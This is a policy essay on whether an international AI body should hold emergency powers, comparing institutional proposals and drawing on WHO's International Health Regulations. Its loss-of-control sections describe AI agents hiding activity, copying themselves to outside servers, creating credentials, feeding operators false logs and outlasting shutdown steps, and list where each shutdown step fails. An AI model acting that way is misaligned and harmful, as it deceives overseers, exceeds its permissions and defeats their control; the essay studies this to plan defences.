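# Emergency powers and rapid-response authority for an international AI body

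## What emergency authority is and what an AI emergency would require

Emergency authority is power beyond a body's ordinary powers that it may use only once someone has recognised an exceptional situation. The condition or decision that activates this authority is the trigger. Most governments have some form of emergency authority. In many US states, a governor who declares a disaster can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property, according to *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Proposals for an international body on advanced AI raise the question of whether it should be able to receive warnings, declare an emergency, coordinate a response or order a halt. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski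 and colleagues (2026) judged that no existing international institution looked well suited to managing a global AI crisis.

The systems at issue are mostly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Building one takes a training run, a long computation in large data centres. This produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes (some prefer "security institutes"), public bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. The institutes work together in an international network, and their agreements with developers give them access that other public bodies lack. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes a formal mandate for crisis response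 as well.

### Five powers

People who call for an international body to "respond to AI emergencies" may have any of five powers in mind.

One power is receiving notifications, which are reports from a state or company to another state or an international body that something serious has happened. The working examples in AI are domestic. California's frontier AI law SB 53, enacted in 2025, set up a channel for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. "Reporting is not response," as The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, puts it, and the power to receive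 notifications gives the office only information.

Declaring an emergency is a separate act, in which an authorised person or body formally finds that an emergency exists. The World Health Organization (WHO) did this for COVID-19 in January 2020. The declaration did not itself close borders or treat patients, and each country then managed the pandemic in its own way.

A body may also recommend measures that no one is required to follow. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that takes actions on a user's behalf), spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that China's state-backed AI industry alliance issued guidance urging organisations to monitor the agent in real time and shut down any risk as soon as they found it.

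Organising assistance means getting people and equipment to whoever needs them. WHO brings medical experts together across borders during outbreaks, and many countries have computer incident response teams that help one another identify and contain attacks. For AI, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company might call on outside experts, vetted in advance, to help patch a vulnerable model.

Binding orders, which a state or company has a legal duty to obey, come last. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports on the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would require the leading AI firms to build a shutdown switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

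These powers are worth distinguishing because a government may accept one and refuse another. A state that would never take orders from an international body might well agree to tell it about accidents. A body can also have one power without another. WHO can declare an emergency but has no power to enforce, and the American bill would create a power to give orders that involves no other country.

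### When an incident becomes an emergency

AI incidents are already common. Jackson (2026) thinks damaging ones may become a persistent feature of life with AI agents, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. If each of them counted as an emergency, emergency authority would never end. Exceptional cases therefore have to be distinguished from the rest, mainly by four features.

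The most obvious requirement is scale. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophe" for events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a threshold they consider consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and the definition in California's law. The OpenClaw case falls well below that threshold. China's national cyber response team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete a user's emails or production data, which would harm that user but would not be an emergency for anyone else.

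Speed matters because an emergency may not leave time for ordinary procedures. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded payment, spread around the world and forced ambulances in Britain to divert. By the evening of the day it began spreading, an independent researcher had stopped it by buying an internet domain name. California's law generally gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state's expert panel wants to cut that to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

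WannaCry also had the third feature, effects that cross borders. The fourth, a need for joint action, bears most directly on an international body, because a body that coordinates states is useful when no single company or government can resolve an emergency alone. Suppose a model causes serious harm in twenty countries and its developer can end the harm by switching it off. The event is large and international, but the governments need only that company to act.

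*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds this into a three-class severity scale. When a system works against the people trying to stop it, the middle class includes international coordination, network shutdowns and cutting off the system's computing power. When the cause is an accident, the middle class includes national shutdowns, and only the top class includes cross-border ones.

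*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident in which people lose control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Some cases would be hard to classify under any rule. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Whether that is an emergency depends on what the copy does next, but a body that waits to find out may act too late.

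### An AI system outside its developer's control

Somani and colleagues define loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This is no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, though that episode was far from a catastrophe.

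The physical response is a series of increasingly blunt steps. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a study from Brown University, set them out as a ladder for the United States:

| Step | Who can take it | Why it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the behaviour | The developer or the firm using the system | The system hides what it does, or nobody watches closely |
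| Disconnect the system and revoke its passwords and keys | The developer or cloud provider | The system holds credentials that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
| Force network firms to cut the facility off | Network carriers, internet exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
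| Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system runs on hardware abroad |

Their illustration shows how several steps can fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer can't switch the agent off because the licence gives the developer no operational control over the adapted version. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so such an agent could be running in smaller and more numerous facilities than those that could have produced it.

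Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an AI agent quickly, and that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Their argument covers only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can.

If a model is dangerous while still in training, suspending public access achieves nothing, and someone has to stop the training run. Either the developer or the data centre operator can do that. California's expert panel proposes that companies and their cloud providers prepare plans for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* ("California moves to take the AI off button from the companies") in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The panel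 admits that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

Responders would also have to remove the system, not just stop it. Gruetzemacher calls stopping the system's activity containment and removing the system neutralisation. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, so it could become active again if responders lifted the restrictions too early.

### Misuse for a cyber or biological attack

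Here the AI follows the instructions of a user who wants to hurt people. The developer can act first, by closing the attacker's account and tightening the model's safeguards. Companies do this regularly on a small scale. OpenAI, for example, has detected and stopped scams, influence operations and malware campaigns that relied on its models. If the attacker runs a downloaded model privately, the developer has no account to close.

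Most of the response to an attack carried out with the help of an AI model takes place outside the AI industry. In a cyberattack, software makers have to patch the flaw, victims have to install the patch, and national cyber agencies have to warn those who haven't. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack, but many organisations, including Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. After a biological attack, the work falls to health authorities, and closing the attacker's AI account does not help people who are already ill. The developer can still tell investigators what the attacker asked and what the model answered, which they may want urgently.

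### The simultaneous failure of widely used models

Many organisations depend on a few model providers. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure across the major ones could bring down dependent systems worldwide, including those in banking, healthcare and food distribution. Even an ordinary defect might cause such a failure.

A shutdown power is of little use when the emergency is itself an outage. The response is to get services running again. The developer withdraws a faulty update, the cloud provider restores its servers, and customers switch to another supplier or to manual procedures, if they have kept any. Governments can press companies to share information, and the regulators of banks or hospitals can help decide what comes back first. A partial shutdown can help when automated systems are passing errors to one another faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher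 recommends automatic circuit-breakers for this, like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. An emergency body designed only for rogue AI would be badly prepared for this kind of failure, so I think choosing its powers is harder than much of the talk about kill switches suggests.

### Who holds the means of response

In all three cases, those who can physically intervene are the developer, the cloud or data-centre company, other private firms and, behind them, national governments. Even governments have limited powers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that California currently has no power to shut down an AI model immediately, and that its panel's recommendations need legislation first. Washington has pressed companies by other means. Earlier in 2026 it imposed export controls on a leading frontier developer, with little justification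 according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Chinese regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, where their authority is strongest.

An international body can take none of these steps itself. It has no servers to isolate or accounts to suspend, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that most international institutions lack the means to constrain either states or AI companies. In an emergency, the developer might be in one country, the data centre in a second and the victims in a third. The body's warning or order would then make a difference only if it reached the governments concerned, they had a legal power they could use in time, the companies were able to do what the governments asked, and no copy of the system was running elsewhere.

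Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that states should build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting AI development on demand. They believe the present course probably ends in human extinction. Many people reject that view, but Barnett and Scher argue that even sceptics should want the ability to stop. Mengesha makes a more modest proposal, in which companies, cloud providers and agencies would file their plans for specified scenarios in advance, so that in a crisis each would know roughly what to expect from the others. Mengesha thinks this transparency may improve coordination a good deal without legal commitments.

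Some people want an international body that can declare emergencies, as WHO does, and others want one that can order a halt. Others prefer duties to notify and assist, as after a nuclear accident, or closer coordination among national authorities, as in a financial crisis. A fifth group wants no new authority. They disagree mostly about whether warnings would arrive in time, whether governments and companies would act on them, and whether anyone could keep emergency powers within limits.

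## Why most lists of functions for an AI body leave out emergencies

Proposals for an international AI body often start from a list of possible institutions sorted by function, such as setting standards or verifying compliance. These lists rarely give emergencies their own category. Of five such works from 2023 and 2024, two leave emergency response out of the body's main functions. A third, a literature review, has a category for it, but the reviewers found hardly anyone proposing an institution to fill it. A UN advisory body included emergency response in its interim report but left it out of its final recommendations nine months later. Some proposals for emergency powers appear under other headings, so the omission is less complete than it first seems.

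### Standards, certificates and inspections

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight functions. Four concern the technology itself: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs to AI such as computing power and data. The paper divides these functions among four possible institutions. One would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and another would set standards and perhaps check compliance. A partnership would spread access to advanced systems, and a joint project would carry out safety research. None of the four would be responsible for receiving accident reports or declaring an emergency.

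Ho and colleagues do mention emergencies briefly. In a footnote, they list accident response among the deployment protocols that safety researchers might study. They also suggest that the access partnership could use its own AI systems to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure and to identify misuse or failures of deployed systems. That could help a good deal in a cyber emergency. But they present this part of the proposal as speculative, and they don't say who would call on the partnership or when.

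They also note that international standard-setting tends to be slow, while rapid AI progress may call for faster action. They suggest that smaller groups of states that lead in AI or have the relevant expertise may at first have to handle urgent risks. This is the closest they come to proposing an emergency procedure. They describe their list as incomplete, so the omission does not show that they think an international body should stay out of emergencies.

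*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed design rather than a list of options. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, as meeting minimum standards for overseeing AI. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, so a government that ignored the standards would lose access to markets. Participating countries could also stop selling specialised chips to uncertified ones. The paper raises the option of certifying only countries that have written these trade restrictions into their own law.

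In their summary of the design, Trager and colleagues argue that the system would allow rapid responses to violations of a standard because national regulators would deal directly with companies. This is the closest thing to emergency response in the summary. But an emergency can happen without a violation. A developer in a certified country could follow every rule and still have its model fail in banks and hospitals around the world. The regulator would have no breach to punish, and a trade ban would not restore any service. The standards could in principle require companies to report such failures and prepare for them, which would help, but each government would still decide for itself whether to warn the others.

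### An emergency category with few proposals in it

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, one of which is "stabilization and emergency response". Such an institution might look for weaknesses that could lead to accidents, warn of incidents and coordinate the response, or stabilize relations between states to prevent an unintended military conflict. Its warnings, which could include formal declarations, would create common knowledge of an emergency, so every government would know about it and know that the others knew.

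They found few proposals for such a body and describe two. Pauwels's Global Foresight Observatory would help countries prepare for the effects of new technologies, including AI. Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board would coordinate national regulators, stop companies from exploiting differences between jurisdictions, and perhaps block uploads of highly dangerous models. As described, neither body would take accident reports or declare an emergency, so the category contains even less than its two entries suggest.

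For this model, people writing about AI had pointed to the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and financial supervisors, and to the alerts that the police organisation Interpol circulates. Maas and Villalobos add two examples that they considered promising but that the literature on AI institutions had apparently not used as models by 2023. One is an international procedure for declaring an emergency, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is a formal status that WHO can declare. The other is a procedure for notifying other states of an emergency, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

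Emergency powers appear elsewhere in the review. In 2013, Wilson proposed a treaty on emerging technologies that would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit AI or other dangerous research if a body of experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about it. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a global watchdog with authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence. Chowdhury proposed a body that could order companies to change generative AI models or halt their use. Gutierrez's initiative would issue alerts like Interpol's, and an arbitration board would hear developers who contested them. Chesterman's proposed agency would give early notification of emergencies.

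Maas and Villalobos place Chowdhury's body under policy coordination and the rest under the enforcement of standards or restrictions. This is reasonable, since these bodies would also do much else. They list a proposal by Mulgan and others for a global database of AI incidents under scientific consensus-building, because its main purpose is to supply facts and analysis. But a reader who looked only at the emergency category would miss all of these proposals.

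Some of them also aren't emergency authority in the strict sense, because a body that could halt a model at any time would need no trigger. Wilson's treaty comes closer, because the experts' finding would be the trigger. Unlike most emergency systems, it would have the experts judge a line of research, perhaps long before that research caused any accident.

### The UN's emergency function

The UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (December 2023), listed seven functions that an international regime for AI should carry out "at least", whether through one institution or a network. The sixth was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response.

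The Advisory Body based its case for this function on dangers that cross borders. It argued that AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain and that AI-enabled cyber tools raise the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. It also argued that automated accounts could spread harmful information fast enough to damage markets and public institutions. It could not rule out an AI system escaping control, and it concluded that "capabilities must be created at a global level to monitor, report, and rapidly respond".

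They suggested that incident reporting could draw on WHO's disease surveillance and on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) practices by which states reassure one another about nuclear safety and security. They also suggested a "techno-prudential" approach, based on how central banks try to make the financial system as a whole more resilient.

The report's table of more detailed tasks goes further than its main text. It includes developing and collectively maintaining "an emergency response capacity, off-switches and other stabilization measures". The Advisory Body thought that regular scientific assessments might take six to twelve months to set up, but that this capacity might take more than 36 months from the report's publication, which means some time after December 2026.

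The interim report leaves most of the practical questions open. It does not specify a trigger, who would decide that an emergency had begun, what the off-switches would turn off, or who would control them. A diagram in the report labels the sixth function only "reporting and peer review", omitting the emergency part. When the Advisory Body listed questions for consultation, it asked about the threshold for red lines, the role of industry, sources of finance and, in general terms, whether it had chosen the right functions. It did not ask specifically about emergency response.

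The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), followed in September. It recommends seven things to create:

- an international scientific panel
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network for developing countries' AI capacity
- a global fund
- a framework for training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

No recommendation creates a capacity for emergency response. The sixth function is reduced mostly to a weaker form of incident reporting. At the policy dialogue, governments could voluntarily share significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond".

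Those are the right incidents to share, because they are the ones in which a government might have needed help from abroad. But a meeting held twice a year can't help during an incident. If something went wrong just after one session, the next might be six months away, when other governments could learn from the event but do little about it. The scientific panel could issue special reports on new risks, which might give some early warning, but publishing an assessment is very different from alerting governments to an accident in progress.

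The Advisory Body wrote that AI may eventually need institutions with more resources and authority, and it included emergency responses among the "harder functions" they might perform, along with verification, enforcement and remedies for harm. Its report ends with reflections on institutional models, including a possible international AI agency. Its reasons for waiting were that nobody knew whether a hopeful or a disastrous future was more likely, that it had chosen to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks, and that large international institutions are difficult to build in practice. It added that it might reconsider if the risks became more acute.

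The two lists serve somewhat different purposes, since the interim report covers what a regime should eventually do and the final report covers what the UN should set up now. The change is still substantial, because the Advisory Body counted emergency response among the minimum functions in December 2023 but by September 2024 treated it as something that might be needed later.

The reasons for postponing an emergency capacity apply better to some of the other harder functions. Governments could start negotiating a verification system once they agreed that the danger was serious, and accept the delay. An emergency capacity is useful only if it exists before the emergency. If it takes more than three years to build, as the interim report estimated, governments that waited for the risks to become acute would probably spend the acute period building it. But an institution designed too early might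 have the wrong powers, because a rogue system and a worldwide outage have to be handled very differently. That is a good argument for starting with something modest, such as a channel for urgent notifications, which would need far less than an off-switch.

### What the lists include

The table compares the five works on three of the powers an emergency body might have. The entries for the final UN report refer to its seven recommendations.

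| List | Year | Functions named | Notification | Declaration | Binding orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 | Safety research, consensus, developing AI, access, standards, help with implementation, monitoring, control of inputs | No | No | No |
| Trager and colleagues | 2023 | Standards, certification of countries, monitoring, enforcement through trade | Not among the main functions | Not among the main functions | Trade restrictions instead |
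| Maas and Villalobos | 2023 | Scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, sharing benefits | Yes, as early warning | Only through a precedent, the PHEIC | Only in proposals under other models |
| UN AI Advisory Body, interim report | 2023 | Assessment, interoperability, standards, beneficial use, shared resources, risk monitoring and emergency response, compliance | Yes, as incident reporting | No | Unclear: "off-switches" with no named holder |
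| UN AI Advisory Body, final report | 2024 | Scientific panel, policy dialogue, standards exchange, capacity network, fund, data framework, AI office | Voluntary, at meetings | No | No |

The power to declare an emergency is the one these lists neglect most. Even the interim UN report moves straight from reporting incidents to coordinating a response, although someone would have to decide which incidents need one. If nobody has that job, each government decides separately, and the coordination may never start.

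### Explanations for the omission

Ho and colleagues don't explain why they leave emergencies out, and the UN advisory body gives reasons only for waiting. Any explanation of the wider pattern therefore has to come from how people put these lists together.

The best-supported explanation is that the lists describe what an institution does in normal times. Ho and colleagues start from the benefits that governments want to spread and the risks they want to reduce, mainly through protocols for responsible development and deployment. They stress that some challenges may need international action before the risks materialise. This starting point leads to ongoing work such as research, standards and monitoring. Emergency response comes up only if someone also asks what happens when prevention fails. The Advisory Body asked something like this in its interim report, where the passage on the sixth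 function opens with a list of things that could go wrong.

There is also good evidence that emergency powers get absorbed into other functions. The clearest case is the proposals that Maas and Villalobos placed under enforcement. Another is the interim UN report, whose sixth function includes a task called "enforcement" that consists of information sharing, dispute resolution and liability rules. Combining the functions can make sense for an institution, since the staff who monitor companies will often be the first to notice an accident. But combining them in a list hides the difference between catching a rule-breaker and helping a country in trouble.

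Lists of functions leave out emergencies partly because they draw on existing proposals and tend to repeat their gaps. Ho and colleagues, for example, drew on existing organisations and proposals. The lists are also less independent than they look because they share authors. Trager, Ho and Carnegie co-wrote both the eight-function paper and the certification proposal, and Villalobos worked on the certification proposal and the literature review. But some proposals to halt dangerous AI work, including Wilson's, were already in circulation, so gaps in earlier proposals can't explain why the lists omit binding orders. The Advisory Body also drew on existing work, surveying research and looking for gaps in nine current initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process, yet it included emergency response in its list.

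The choice of precedents probably matters more. Maas and Villalobos report that a significant part of the literature refers to an "IAEA for AI", and that people mostly have in mind the agency's safeguards department, which checks whether states are keeping their nuclear commitments. Ho and colleagues likewise cite the IAEA for its inspections and its bank of nuclear fuel. Inspections address one of their main worries, that states will undercut one another's commitments, whereas accident notification addresses a different one. The Advisory Body departed from this pattern by mentioning nuclear safety. But it did not name WHO among the eleven institutions it said it had reviewed for lessons, and its discussion of functions mentions WHO only as a model for reporting. The texts show that people borrowed selectively from the IAEA, but we can only guess whether they overlooked its accident work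 or considered it and set it aside.

Perhaps some authors expected any international response to come too late. Maas and Villalobos raise this as a possible criticism of emergency bodies, but they do not say that anyone left such bodies out for this reason.

The texts give little support to the idea that emergencies were left out because governments guard their sovereignty most closely in a crisis. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder and that states may fear for their secrets, yet they include monitoring and the control of inputs. Letting the body receive accident reports would be a much smaller concession for a government than either of these. If the lists had been drawn up to avoid sensitive functions, they would have included accident reports and left out inspections, but the opposite happened. The final UN report is a partial exception, since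 the "practical challenges" that the Advisory Body cites may well include reluctant governments, though the Body does not say so explicitly.

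## The case for a body that declares emergencies, on the World Health Organization's pattern

Under the UN's interim design, nobody was responsible for deciding whether an incident had become an emergency. In public health, the Director-General of WHO makes that decision and then tells every government. A similar arrangement for AI would let an official declare an emergency but not give orders.

A body that declares emergencies could give governments information they lack in a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues count disagreement over basic facts, among allies as well as rivals, as an obstacle to cooperation on AI. Governments also can't be sure what the others will do. Suppose a model has copied itself to data centres in ten countries. A government that shuts down its own data centre loses the services that run there and achieves little if the other nine leave theirs on. It might well act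 if it expected them to act too. If a body they all trusted publicly confirmed the danger, each government would know that the danger was real and that the others had heard the same thing at the same time.

Mengesha cites some evidence that this kind of uncertainty matters. In experiments modelled on climate change, a group avoids a disaster only if its members together contribute enough. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player's doubts about the others, and thinks international health rules reduce such doubts during an outbreak by creating common knowledge. But governments may not behave like players in an experiment, and a declaration would settle only part of the uncertainty, because governments would still have to guess whether their neighbours would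 pay for a response.

The case therefore depends on plans that governments have agreed in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues want draft treaties that already include red lines and are ready to use in a crisis, and national rules that specify what triggers emergency decisions. Chatham House adds that international organisations can activate their own protocols without waiting for states to reach consensus. For instance, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. A declaration would be a common signal to start these plans. Without one, each plan needs its own trigger, and the participants may begin at different times.

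Governments would not have to hand over command to a body that declares emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements. A declaring body could work without either concession, because it would need reports of events rather than access to models, and its advice would not be binding. But it would have to be right most of the time. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed emergencies let harm build up.

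### From a local report to a notification

The model for such a body is the International Health Regulations (IHR), which WHO describes as legally binding on 196 countries. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the full text with the latest amendments. Each country designates an office, the National IHR Focal Point, that WHO can reach at any hour. Local health services must be able to detect disease or deaths above the level expected for the time and place, and national officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

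Those officials use a decision chart in Annex 2 of the IHR. Even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For other events, including outbreaks of cholera and Ebola, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
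4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If any two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO.

The threshold is lower than it looks. According to the guidance attached to the chart, an event is serious if the country needs outside help to investigate it, and it can be serious before anyone has fallen ill. Enquiries from foreign officials or the international media are enough to answer yes to the fourth question. A few cases of pneumonia with no deaths could qualify if the cause is unknown and foreign journalists are asking about it. The government only has to conclude that there may be an emergency.

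The government then has 24 hours to notify WHO. That period starts when officials assess the event, so it doesn't include weeks when nobody notices an outbreak or days when a local official holds back a report. After notifying, the government must keep sending what it has, such as laboratory results and case numbers. A government with too little information to answer the four questions "should" still consult WHO. Before the 2024 amendments, the wording was "may".

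WHO can also use reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press. Before acting on one, it must ask the government concerned to verify it. The government must reply within 24 hours and provide the information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the event. If the government refuses the offer, WHO should share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. Before 2024, the wording here too was "may" rather than "should".

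WHO's confidentiality rules favour governments. WHO generally keeps a government's notification from other states until it declares an emergency, confirms that the disease has spread across borders or has evidence that the country can't contain it. This makes early reporting less risky for governments. But WHO can protect the identity of an unofficial source only where it has good reason, which might deter a doctor who fears the authorities.

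### The declaration and what follows

To declare a PHEIC, the Director-General applies a stricter test than the one in Annex 2. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the government concerned. If they agree that there is an emergency, an Emergency Committee of outside experts advises on what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the Committee also advises on whether there is an emergency.

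The Director-General chooses the Committee's members from a standing roster, and they should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. That state may present its views but cannot ask to postpone the meeting. The Committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision, which the affected state cannot veto.

After a declaration, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states. They can range from no special measures, through contact tracing and quarantine, to refusing entry to travellers. The Director-General must consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect people equally well. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time, and none may continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The Assembly,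 WHO's governing body, normally meets every May, so this limit falls between one and two years after the declaration. The declaration itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General, after consulting the Committee again, decides that the event no longer meets the definition.

A country may adopt stricter measures than WHO recommends if they have a scientific basis and no less restrictive alternative would work. If a stricter measure stops or delays travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, the country must report the measure and its health reasons to WHO within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask it to reconsider, and any affected country can request talks. The IHR set no penalty for ignoring any of this, and governments often have ignored it, but a government that closes its border still has to give written reasons that other governments can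 read.

### The 2024 amendments and the United States

On 1 June 2024 the Health Assembly amended the IHR to add a level above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General may declare one only for a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely to and within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action. A high risk of the first three is enough, so the Director-General can act before hospitals are full.

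Under the new level, WHO can still issue only non-binding recommendations. Other amendments commit WHO to working for fair access to vaccines and other health products during either kind of emergency, and set up a financing mechanism and a committee to support implementation. The Assembly did not add a level below the PHEIC for a worrying event that falls short of an emergency. An AI body would probably need one, since people will often have to act on early signs that may not lead to an emergency.

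The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries. For four that had rejected an earlier set of amendments, the date was 19 September 2026, unless they rejected these as well. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, so the pandemic emergency provisions don't apply to it. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. It is less clear whether the country is still bound by the older version of the IHR. Countries outside WHO can be parties to the IHR and can withdraw from it with six months' notice, but the text has no specific rule for a country that leaves WHO.

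American officials defended the rejection partly on grounds of national sovereignty. This is a problem for the argument that a declaring body leaves governments in command, because WHO can only advise and the United States still objected. Many of the largest AI companies are based in the United States, so an AI body on this pattern would depend on that country for much of its information. The US government might take a different view of a body devoted to AI, but its treatment of WHO is a bad sign.

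In May 2025 the Assembly also adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on prevention, research and fair access to vaccines and treatments. Governments left the details of one of its most disputed parts, how to share pathogen samples and the benefits of research on them, to an annex that is still unfinished. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. Chatham House suggests that people drafting agreements for an AI crisis could likewise leave enforcement and the sharing of burdens until later. That may be the only way to get a text, but it has left the Pandemic Agreement not yet in force.

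### Proposals for an AI counterpart

Since Maas and Villalobos pointed to the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an unused model, several writers have drawn on the International Health Regulations (IHR), though they want different things from them.

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* comes close to the PHEIC approach by asking who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when false messages are flooding their feeds. It cites WHO's power to declare a health emergency as part of an existing general model. But the author does not want new, complicated institutions to oversee AI, arguing that governments already have the legal tools and need to agree on how and when to use them.

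The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) treats the International Health Regulations (IHR) as a useful reference for sharing information, giving early warning and intervening quickly when a risk suddenly spreads. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and contributors to the report came from universities, institutes and companies including Alibaba and Tencent. The report proposes a cross-border network to monitor AI, within a framework such as the UN, to which developers and others would disclose safety incidents. It also warns against simply copying existing institutions, because AI risks cross more fields and have boundaries that are harder to define.

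Mengesha borrows the IHR's idea of escalating warnings to a deadline. Those who file response plans in Mengesha's proposed registry might have to post a bond, which they would lose if the trigger named in their plan occurred and they failed to act. Mengesha does not tie the registry to an international declaration, but a declaration could be one of the triggers, which would give it consequences that an ordinary warning lacks.

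People have also started work on the thresholds. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites Annex 2 and the EU's criteria for classifying computer incidents at financial firms.

### The four questions for an AI event

An AI version of Annex 2 might look like this:

| Question for an outbreak | Question for an AI event | An example of a yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
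| Is the public health impact serious? | Has the event caused serious harm, or could it? | Hospitals lose a service they depend on, or the developer needs outside help to contain the system |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Did the system do something that its developer's tests had not predicted? | A model copies itself to an outside server |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the harm reach other countries before anyone can stop it? | Copies run on hardware in several countries |
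| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Are other governments likely to block the model or cut network connections? | A foreign regulator suspends the service |

The two-yes rule works well for the worst cases. Colgan and colleagues imagine a rogue agent that breaks into hundreds of organisations and feeds its operator false logs. For that agent, the answers to the first two questions would be yes, and probably the other two as well. A worldwide failure of a popular model would qualify on the first and third questions, even though nobody had attacked anything or broken a rule. The affected governments would have to notify the body, and they should, because other countries may be about to lose the same service.

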